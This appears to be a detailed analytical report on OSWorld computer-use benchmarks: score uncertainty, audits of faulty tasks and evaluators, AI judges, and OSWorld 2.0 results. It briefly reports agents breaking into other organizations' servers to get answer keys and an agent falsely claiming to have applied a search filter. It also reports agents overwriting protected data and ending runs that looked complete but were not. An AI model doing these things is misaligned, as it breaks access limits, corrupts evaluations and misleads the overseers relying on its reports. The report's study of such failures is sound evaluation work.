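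| Comparison | Gap | 95% margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (86.1%) and Opus 4.8 (83.4%) | 2.7 | 5.2 | No |
| Opus 4.8 (83.4%) and GPT-5.5 (78.7%) | 4.7 | 5.7 | No |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (90.2%) and Fable 5 (86.0%) | 4.2 | 4.7 | No |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (90.2%) and Opus 5 (83.4%) | 6.8 | 4.9 | Yes |

The order of the leading models is therefore mostly undecided, and a new record by one point tells a buyer almost nothing.

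These margins are wider than they need to be, because the agents attempted the same tasks. If both pass an easy task, it says nothing about which is better. Only the tasks where they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the first agent passes and c the number that only the second passes. The margin is then

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The Intelligence-Indeed Agent passed about 15 more tasks than Fable 5. If it won 20 of the tasks on which they disagreed and lost 5, the margin of error is 2.7 points, which is smaller than its lead, so the lead is clear. If it won 40 and lost 25, the margin of error is 4.4 points, which is larger than the lead, so the lead remains in doubt. Readers can check this for verified runs because the recordings are published. For scores that developers report themselves, they would need task-by-task results.

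The same agent's score also varies between runs. Ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The sampling formula would give 2.5 because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks, which stay the same between runs. At 1.5, two single runs of one agent can easily differ by 2 points and will occasionally differ by 4. Most verified scores come from a single run, and Yutori's copy lists their standard deviation as 0.0 because there was no second run to compare.

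A bug in a scaffold, a faulty task or training on the test can move a score by several points in the same direction on every run, and this arithmetic doesn't account for any of them.

### What the tasks measure

One of Epoch AI's two reviewers inspected every task, and the other checked a random sample. They concluded that a near-perfect score would mean an agent can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular free programs. They found most tasks representative of what people do on computers, although each is usually a small part of a larger job.

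By Epoch AI's estimates, the terminal-only tasks (15%) and those where scripts can replace much of the clicking (30%) make up almost half of the benchmark. Some of the terminal-only tasks ask for a terminal outright, such as one in which the user wants to force a frozen word processor to close from the command line. Others can be done either way. An agent can install a VS Code extension through the menus, or with a single command:

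```
code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix
```

This mix of tasks affects how to read the leaderboard. Epoch AI observed that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen, and the 90.2% agent can run code. Agents without such tools may still run code, however. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4, in a scaffold without them, installed two Python packages to build a table of contacts.

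Writing scripts can only take an agent part of the way to a high score. An agent that passed every task in both of Epoch AI's groups would score 45%, and to reach 83.4% it would still need to pass about 70% of the remaining tasks. Some of those are deliberately impossible and need no clicking, but most require using the interface. Current scores are therefore strong evidence of skill with graphical programs, although a rise of a few points could come entirely from better scripting.

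The tasks also test whether an agent can guess what the user meant. An agent might know how to align text, for example, and still fail because it aligned the box instead. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often working out the intent was by far the hardest part of a task. They disagreed about which instructions were too vague, and the reviewer who better knew the usual conventions for slides or code was less likely to object.

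People passed 72% of tasks, so ambiguity made them fail at most 28%. Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity therefore affects at most 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher because people may have guessed correctly on many unclear ones.

### Agents take more steps than people need

The leaderboards record success and turn limits but not how long an agent took. An agent that spends an hour changing a font gets the same credit as one that does it in ten seconds.

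In OSWorld-Human, Abhyankar and colleagues recorded how people solve each task and found a median of six actions. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the average agent run on the original benchmark takes about 30 steps. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, because the 5% of tasks that need more than 50 actions raise the average. But the difference suggests that agents often take several times as many steps as necessary.

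The time an agent takes is harder to estimate. At 20 seconds per step, which is within the range Bonatti and colleagues estimated in 2024, 30 steps take ten minutes. The median time for people was under two minutes. Current models may be slower on hard turns. A model that used all 128,000 tokens Anthropic now allows would take 21 minutes on a single turn, assuming 100 tokens per second.

Some agents need far fewer turns. In November 2025, GBOX Agent reached 64.2% with a limit of 15 turns, higher than CoACT-1 had scored with 150. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small open model, scored 46.9% with 15 turns and only a point more with 50. Fewer turns usually means less waiting, but in both comparisons one turn can contain several actions or a long script.

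### Passing the human baseline

In July 2025, XLANG Lab said CoACT-1 had reached 84.4% of human capability. This figure is its score divided by the human score of about 72%. It isn't a measure of ability, because an agent can match people's total while failing tasks that nearly everyone can do.

OSAgent was the first in these two lists to report a score above the human figure of 72.36%, in October 2025. The first verified score above it was Agent S3's 72.6% two months later, with ten attempts per task. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These last two scores exceed the human figure by less than half a point, which doesn't mean much because the human figure also has sampling error. With 369 tasks, its 95% margin is about 4.6 points. The scores above 83% are clearly higher than the human figure, even allowing for sampling error in both.

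On full OSWorld runs, agents now complete more of these short tasks than computer science students did when they first used the software. That is an achievement, given that the best agents failed seven out of eight tasks in 2024. The student baseline is limited, though, because the students were new to the software and worked on the tasks before they were repaired. The comparison also leaves out speed, and people are probably still faster.

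An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. A score of 83.4% could mean that an agent always passes the same 301 tasks, or that it has an 83.4% chance of passing every task in the benchmark. A user could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but would have to check all of the second agent's work because any job might fail. The limits are clearer on longer work, such as OSWorld 2.0, where Opus 4.8 finished only 20.6% of the tasks.

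### Windows and macOS

The whole record above is for Ubuntu. Separate benchmarks cover Windows and macOS, with different tasks and evaluators.

The closest comparison is the 2025 experiment in which an agent using GPT-4o and Jedi-7B scored somewhat higher on Windows Agent Arena than on OSWorld. The agent therefore wasn't limited to Linux, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the higher score doesn't show that Windows is easier.

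In a study by Wang and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, adding training data from a second operating system improved a model's results on the first. But a model trained on only one system did worse on the other than a model trained on that one. An agent that scores 85% on Ubuntu will therefore probably be useful on a Mac, but its score there has to be measured separately.

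## Audits of the tasks and the scoring scripts

Several groups have audited OSWorld, looking mainly for correct work that its evaluators reject and, less often, for passes that agents didn't earn.

### The 2025 repair

OSWorld's designers had spent 400 hours on checking, but companies and research groups using the benchmark still reported about 300 problems in the 15 months after its release in April 2024. These users included OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. About ten people at XLANG Lab spent roughly two months verifying and fixing the problems. The lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected.

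Some problems came from websites that had changed or that blocked agents. In many other cases, a task had more good answers than its designers had thought of. One task asks the agent to join two CSV files, which usually have the column names in the first row. The instruction doesn't mention those header rows. With two invented files, an agent could reasonably produce either of these results:

| Line | File 1 | File 2 | Result with one header | Result with both headers |
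|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | name,age | name,age | name,age | name,age |
| 2 | Ana,31 | Ben,45 | Ana,31 | Ana,31 |
| 3 | | | Ben,45 | name,age |
| 4 | | | | Ben,45 |

Another task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent can follow this instruction by selecting both paragraphs together, which also changes the empty line, or by formatting them separately, which doesn't.

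Some GIMP tasks were unclear about whether the agent should resize the whole image or only a layer, one of the stacked sheets that make up a picture. Resizing a layer leaves the picture at its old dimensions, so an evaluator that checks for one result rejects the other. In a VS Code task about customizing the background, the designers had found no built-in option and marked the task as impossible. Agents found an extension that could do it, but only the answer FAIL earns credit in a task marked impossible.

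XLANG Lab preferred to change the evaluator rather than the instruction, to keep scores as comparable as possible. For the CSV task, this meant accepting every valid way of joining the files. Other evaluators now ignore a missing dollar sign in a spreadsheet cell or accept a range of shades for "purple". The e-book evaluator used to multiply several partial scores and now averages them. If five parts each match 90%, the score is now 90% instead of 59%.

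Where this wasn't enough, the lab rewrote the instruction. Some tasks now tell the agent to use only a program's built-in features. This restriction can make a supposedly impossible task actually impossible, although few users would think to add it.

According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions, which is more rewriting than the lab's stated preference suggests. The repair also depended largely on reports from laboratories that compete on the benchmark. These laboratories have more reason to report tasks that their agents failed unfairly than tasks that they passed unfairly, so the repair probably fixed more unfair failures than unfair passes.

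In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that, before the repair, website changes had broken 13 of 46 Chrome tasks. They estimated that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points on that part of the benchmark. The estimate is better read as an upper limit. The broken tasks make up 28% of the 46, so UI-TARS would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have completed all of them.

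### Errors that remained

After the repair, Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36 of 361. It based the figure on how often its two reviewers agreed, and it considers the rate normal for an AI benchmark.

Some reference answers are wrong. In one task, the agent has to calculate a median price after filling in missing values. The reference file gives 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Some evaluators check for things the user never asked for. The task about renting a car in Boston gives only the dates, but its evaluator also requires a pickup and return time of 12 PM. Others are too lax and accept any change in the right direction, even if the result is impractical.

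A few of the instructions themselves are faulty. In one task, the user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted page and asks "What should I do?", so an agent could answer the question by explaining the fix without applying it. In another, the user wants a list of the films they have not seen from the "IMDB Top 30 list", but the reviewers could not identify that list.

If all 36 of these tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above about 90%. The record of 90.2% is slightly higher, which is possible because lax evaluators make some faulty tasks easier, agents can guess what an unclear instruction means, and the maintainers may have fixed some of the tasks since the review. The maintainers had already changed about 10% of the instructions between the July 2025 update and Epoch AI's review, so the error estimate applies only to one version of the benchmark.

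### A second look at 150 failures

Dong and colleagues examined recordings of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to find out how often such scores are wrong. They took 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified (19 from each of three agents) and the other 93 from four web benchmarks.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately reviewed each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They assigned each run to one of four groups:

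- **Genuine failure:** the agent did not complete the task.
- **False negative:** the agent completed the task, but the evaluator rejected the result.
- **Broken task:** a fault in the task or its environment made success impossible.
- **Unclear:** the recording doesn't settle the matter.

For the genuine failures, the judges also chose a cause. They disagreed about the group or the cause in 74 runs. Two sets of human reviewers then labeled those 74 runs, plus 30 on which the judges had agreed, without seeing the judges' answers or each other's. The reviewers' labels decided these 104 cases, by majority vote where they differed. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the answer the two judges had agreed on.

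| Benchmark | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | Genuine failures | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 47 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 16 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **15.3%** | **122** | **5** |

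Overall, 23 of the 150 verdicts of failure were wrong. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the evaluator rejected its answer. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one agent got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

Most of OSWorld's eight false negatives resembled the CSV problem, in that the evaluator didn't allow for a valid solution. One of its broken tasks was about the computer's battery percentage. Linux lists batteries and power adapters in the folder `/sys/class/power_supply`, which was empty because the virtual machine had no battery. Restoring the snapshot couldn't fix this because the snapshot had no battery either.

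These rates are uncertain. OSWorld's 17.5% comes from only 57 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 29%. The reviewers also differed on how many verdicts were wrong. Among the 104 runs they all reviewed, Claude found 8, GPT-5.5 and one group of people found 14 each, and the other group found 21.

A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for the fact that two reviewers would sometimes agree by chance:

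κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two AI judges put 92.7% of the runs in the same group. Because most runs were genuine failures, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.71. The two groups of people reached a kappa of 0.59 on their 104 runs, which included all the runs the AI judges had disagreed on. Agreement between people and AI judges on those runs was much lower, at 0.19 to 0.32.

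The judges also needed the screenshots to find many of the errors. With only the agents' written logs, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

### Why the agents really failed

For each of the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues recorded the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not noticing or checking the result of an action | 48 | 39.3% |
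| Poor planning or misreading the task | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out an action wrongly | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% |
| Could not be classified | 8 | 6.6% |

The most common single mistake, which occurred in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. A WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions with identical screenshots, although it might also flag an agent that was waiting for a page to load.

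Only nine of the 122 failures began with the agent choosing the wrong place or control. In 2024, the OSWorld paper reported inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of GPT-4V's failures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer audit counted only the first decisive mistake and 75 of its failures came from web benchmarks. The two AI judges also agreed much less about causes (a kappa of 0.41) than about verdicts. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that inaccurate clicking is no longer the main reason agents fail.

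### Correcting a score

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so it failed 16.5% of the tasks. If 17.5% of those failures were wrong, correcting them would add

16.5 × 0.175 ≈ 2.9 percentage points,

for a score of 86.4%. Part of this comes from counting broken tasks as passes, although nobody could have completed them. The false negatives alone would add 2.3 points.

Neither figure is a safe correction, because the 17.5% comes from other agents' failures. If those agents had scored 60%, wrong verdicts would have affected 7% of all tasks (17.5% of the 40% they failed). If a better agent also did those tasks correctly and the evaluators still rejected its work, the same 7% would make up 42% of its failures, and the correction would be 7 points instead of 2.9. But a better agent may also be better at guessing which result the evaluator expects, which would make the correction smaller.

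A second check of OSWorld failures suggests a larger correction for a weaker agent. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes 159 tasks on which some of Agent S3's ten attempts passed and others failed. An AI judge picks one attempt to submit, and on 35 of these tasks the scoring scripts failed the attempt it picked. Agent S3's developers reviewed those 35 and found only 12 real mistakes. Accepting the other 23 would raise the agent's score from 69.9% to 76.3%. Those 23 are about 21% of all its failures, close to the rate that Dong and colleagues found. But the developers were judging their own agent, and they too rechecked only failures.

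Undeserved passes change the calculation. If *p* is the reported score, *w* the share of failures that are wrong and *u* the share of passes that are undeserved, then

corrected score = p × (1 − u) + (1 − p) × w.

For a score of 83.5% and *w* of 17.5%, the corrected score equals the reported score if 3.5% of the passes are undeserved, and falls to 78.0% if 10% are. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit gives no estimate of *u*.

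*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of robot simulations, reports corrections in both directions for the same recorded runs. One robot-control model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.0% because 3.3% of its successes were undeserved and none of its failures were scored wrongly. Three other models on the same benchmark lost about as much. Robot simulations use different checks, so these rates don't apply to OSWorld, but the example shows why auditing only failures can make a benchmark look too harsh when it is actually too generous.

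### Undeserved passes and public answers

The audit by Dong and colleagues found no WorkArena runs wrongly marked as failures, but the benchmark's evaluators can still be too lenient. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) compared correct runs with versions that also made a change nobody had requested. WorkArena passed the altered version in all 36 valid pairs. These constructed tests show that the evaluators can miss unrequested changes, but not how often ordinary agents make such changes and still pass.

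OSWorld's public reference files could also produce undeserved passes. Even if an agent never downloads these files during a run, its model may have been trained on them, which would raise the agent's score without making it better at using a computer. Epoch AI rated the risk of this contamination as medium.

The risk of agents looking up answers is probably higher now that they are more capable. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI security incident in which agents broke into other organizations' servers to get answer keys for a test. Testers can block internet access for tasks that don't need it and log what the agent opens during tasks that do. Neither measure helps if the answers were in the training data.

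An agent that regularly gives the same wrong answers as the reference files may have seen those files, although it could also have made the designers' mistakes independently. Keeping the whole benchmark secret would reduce the risk that agents have seen the answers, but it would also make outside audits much harder. Epoch AI, for example, could find the wrong median only because the answer was public.

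### Scripts or AI judges

An AI judge can accept a solution that the task's designers didn't think of, which would avoid many false negatives, but it can also pass failed runs. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared scoring scripts and AI judges with expert reviews of 1,302 runs by web agents. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the scripts' passes, but the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A judge based on GPT-4o passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but the experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes.

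The scripts therefore tended to give scores that were too low, and the judge gave scores that were too high. On WebArena, both also put two of the agents in the wrong order:

| Agent | Experts | Scripts | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

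Many of the scripts' errors came from matching text too strictly. One script rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name by itself. The judge was easier for the agent to mislead than the scripts were. In one run, the agent reported applying a search filter that it had failed to apply, and the judge accepted the claim.

Later judges make fewer of these mistakes. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tested judges on 272 human-labeled OSWorld-Verified runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compared three judges on 140 web runs. One of them, the new Universal Verifier, selects the most relevant screenshots for each task requirement.

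| Judge | Runs | Successful runs it passed | Failed runs it passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5V | OSWorld-Verified | 77% | 17% |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | Web | 76% | 45% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | Web | 67% | 22% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | Web | 68% | 1% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. On a second set of 106 web runs, it passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. Replacing such scripts with a judge like this one would still leave false negatives.

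Wang and colleagues split 305 long desktop tasks into subgoals and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest recent judge, decide which ones an agent had completed. It judged 94.1% of the subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. It was much worse at recognizing when a subgoal was impossible, scoring 61.9 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure where people scored 91.6. That would be a serious weakness on OSWorld, where 30 tasks depend on this judgment.

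Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.4% of phone runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) and on 89.3% of a set of web runs in *AgentRewardBench*. Reviewers may also apply different criteria. The Universal Verifier team rechecked 30 of the runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had called successful and considered 8 of them failures.

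For most OSWorld tasks, a script is still the better first check. It gives the same answer every time, and it can read things that never appear on the screen. One task requires the agent to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. A judge given only screenshots may be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded, but a script can read the file's size. A script is also easier to repair, because fixing one faulty rule doesn't affect the scores of unrelated tasks, while changing the model behind a judge can affect all of them.

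Judges are more useful for choosing which of the scripts' verdicts people should recheck, provided the judges review passes as well as failures. Wang and colleagues spent about $250 in total running GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge at its highest reasoning setting, while their human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours for each task.

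## Hour-long workflows: OSWorld 2.0

Most tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0, the June 2026 successor, around complete workflows. Two annotators estimated how long each of its 108 tasks would take a skilled person. The median estimate was about 1.6 hours, and 69.6% of the tasks had estimates above an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

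Research, education and creative production account for more than 40% of the tasks. Other tasks cover engineering, finance and administration. Besides the 31 imitation websites, agents use programs such as FreeCAD for mechanical design, Shotcut for video and MuseScore for sheet music. About 65% of the tasks need at least two programs or websites.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, given a talk at Stanford and now wants the costs reimbursed. The instruction says that the receipts are in the email inbox, that the bank account shows the charges, and that an earlier report contains the user's personal details. A guideline for travel claims is already open. *OSWORLD 2.0* follows one agent through the 493 turns it took:

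1. It reads the guideline, which gives a separate account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. It opens the receipts. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes. The agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
3. At turn 139, it opens the earlier report to find the employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else.
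4. At turn 249, it filters the bank account by travel and compares four charges with the receipts.
5. At turn 274, it runs a script that puts pictures of the evidence into three documents.
6. From turn 290, it fills in the claim form. It submits the claim at turn 492, with five expense lines and the three documents attached.

The agent earned a partial score of 0.76. It got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments. The run counts as a failure under binary completion. This is strict but reasonable, because a finance office might well send the claim back.

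A new email can also arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

### Checkpoints, AI judges and a simulated user

Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, such as a correct amount or an attached file. The evaluator checks them all at the end, so the agent can do the work in any order. If checkpoint i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, then

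partial score = Σ wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent met the checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. A task counts as complete only if the partial score is exactly 1. With 27 equal checkpoints, an agent that misses one gets a partial score of 96% and no credit for completion.

Scripts determine most of the score. AI judges determine 11.53% of it overall and at most half on any one task. The judges handle questions that are hard to script, such as whether an email suits its recipient, by answering yes or no to each item on a checklist. To test the judges, the designers took three states from each of 20 tasks and compared four models' answers with people's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose as the judge, agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the other three models agreed on 93.0% to 94.9%.

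A 1.5% error rate on such a small share of the score hardly affects the partial score. It affects binary completion more. If a task has five judged checkpoints and the errors are independent, a flawless run has about a 7% chance of getting at least one wrong verdict.

Sonnet 4.6 also plays the user. When an agent asks a question, Sonnet answers only from facts that the designers supplied for that task. People reviewed its answers in 400 test situations and found them all reasonable.

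In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. An agent should notice the shortfall and ask for a new certificate before submitting. Opus 4.7 did this and then submitted the application, but it lost part of the score because the evaluator standardized the data incorrectly. Auditors found the same kind of scoring error in the original benchmark.

The designers had tried to remove such errors before the release. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring script, two people did the whole task, and several AI agents attempted it. The designers looked for both unfair failures and undeserved passes. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the script checks only the stops, an agent could pass with a driving route.

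### The first results

The table shows the results on the June release. Every agent worked from screenshots and had up to 500 turns per task. The Claude and GPT models used their highest reasoning settings. Batched actions let a model make several tool calls in one turn.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
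| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 | $2.40 |
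| Kimi 2.6, single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | 179 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | 174 | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 finished about 22 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14, but they got about equally far on the tasks they didn't finish. Finished tasks contribute 20.6 points to Opus 4.8's partial score, so its unfinished ones average

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%.

The same calculation gives 42% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 leads almost entirely because it finishes more tasks.

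The choice of measure can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 with batched actions, but Opus 4.7 finishes more tasks. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score. Binary completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job without having to redo it. The partial score is more useful for measuring progress on tasks that agents rarely finish.

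With only 108 tasks, chance has a large effect on binary completion. The 95% margin for Opus 4.8 is

1.96 × √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108) = 7.6 percentage points,

which gives a range of 13.0% to 28.2%. Opus 4.8's lead of eight tasks over GPT-5.5 is larger than the margin for agents tested on the same tasks only if GPT-5.5 finished no more than four tasks that Opus 4.8 failed.

Repeating the test would show how much the agents vary from run to run, but it is expensive. One run costs about $7,800 in model fees for Opus 4.8 and about $2,750 for GPT-5.5, so five runs of Opus 4.8 would cost about $39,000. Per finished task, the cost is about $350 for Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. These figures don't include the time someone would need to check which tasks the agent had finished.

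### Several actions in one turn

Batching raised binary completion by 2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.3 points for Opus 4.7. Those gains are only about two and five tasks, so they could be partly luck. Opus 4.7's partial score didn't rise.

Batching had a much clearer effect on turns, roughly halving them for both models, although the models made far more tool calls. It also lowered the cost slightly. With fewer turns, an agent spends less time waiting for the model and is less likely to reach the limit. The turn or time limit substantially restricted about a quarter of Opus 4.7's single-action runs. GPT-5.5, which always batches, almost never had this problem, and its completion rate was about the same with 150, 300 and 500 turns.

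The disadvantage of batching is that an agent chooses several actions before it sees the result of the first. Batching works best for predictable sequences, such as filling in the fields of a form that is already open.

### Longer tasks and short but difficult ones

*OSWORLD 2.0* also gives the completion rates of four models by how long a skilled person would need:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
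|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of these models finished any of the 17 longest tasks. This doesn't prove that they can't, because an agent with a 16% chance of finishing each one would fail all 17 about one time in 20. Still, success rates decline consistently enough from the shortest tasks to the longest to suggest that length matters.

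Even on tasks under 45 minutes, the best model finished fewer than one in four, so length isn't the only source of difficulty. The designers averaged the partial scores of five models on each task. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents, with an average above 0.7, while 44% had an average below 0.3. A person can close a moving window or check a video clip in seconds, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may struggle with both.

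### Scores since June

Later models have done much better. The table lists results from Steel.dev.

| Agent | Tester | Reported conditions | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | Release not given | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 72.6% | not given |
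| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Average of five runs | 70.6% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August release, offline tasks only, best of three runs | 69.2% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 500 turns, batched actions | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 500 turns | 62.7% | 27.3% |

Because the conditions differ, the order of the top entries is unreliable, but progress within one company is easier to see. Anthropic reports partial scores of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5, a gain of about 15 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains over the previous models. Vellum gives Anthropic's completion rates as 36.1% for Fable 5 and 41.7% for Fable 5.1, so even the better of the two left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

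Agents are also getting faster and cheaper. OpenAI simulated response times and found that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Both times are below the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task, but OpenAI's figures cover only the offline tasks. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports a cost of $15.70 per task for its agent Sai.

Steel.dev's list has no OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

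### Keeping the record outside the agent

In the expense-claim task, an agent reads an account code at turn 9 and enters it almost 300 turns later. By then, the code is buried under hundreds of screenshots and actions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a scaffold that keeps a separate record of the task.

The scaffold divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a list of requirements, facts and finished files, and assigns one small job at a time. An executor does the job without seeing the full history of earlier jobs. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything and reports what the executor achieved. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The cycle repeats up to 25 times.

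With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, binary completion on the June release rose from 2.8% (three tasks) to 8.3% (nine tasks), and the partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%. The model also produced 3.6 times as many output tokens, about a quarter of them for auditing.

The scaffold also changed what the agent could do. In the official run, Qwen controlled the mouse and keyboard. Ma and colleagues added an executor with direct tools for running commands, editing files and testing code, so a task that took many clicks in the official run might take one command in theirs. Their OSWorld 2.0 results don't separate the benefit of these tools from that of the record and the auditor. The higher score is a fair measure of the whole system, but weaker evidence that the model became better at using a desktop.

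Their test on WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 tasks that use both the screen and the command line, is a closer comparison. Both versions used Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and the new scaffold raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. This suggests better record-keeping and checking produced much of the gain.

Ma and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7 on part of OSWorld 2.0. Their results table shows a rise from 20.6% to 35.3% on 34 tasks, a gain of five completed tasks. The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit 35 tasks. Either sample is too small to measure the gain precisely.

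### Lost constraints, missed messages and skipped checks

The purchase-order task in OSWorld 2.0 shows several common failures. The agent, working as an accountant, must fill in a form using rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only once will apply outdated rules, even if it fills in the form without any other mistakes.

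GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules but also missed the late approval and changed the protected row.

In other tasks, agents lost track of requirements that were in the instruction from the start, such as a file format or a naming rule. In the visa task, weaker agents guessed that the application was ready and submitted it with financial evidence missing.

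Many agents also stopped too early. The designers had GPT-5.5 label the behavior in each run from a written report, and people then checked the labels. Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of runs ended with important work or checks still to do. In at least 84% of each model's runs, the final result looked plausible or was partly complete but got some required detail wrong. Recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of every model's activity.

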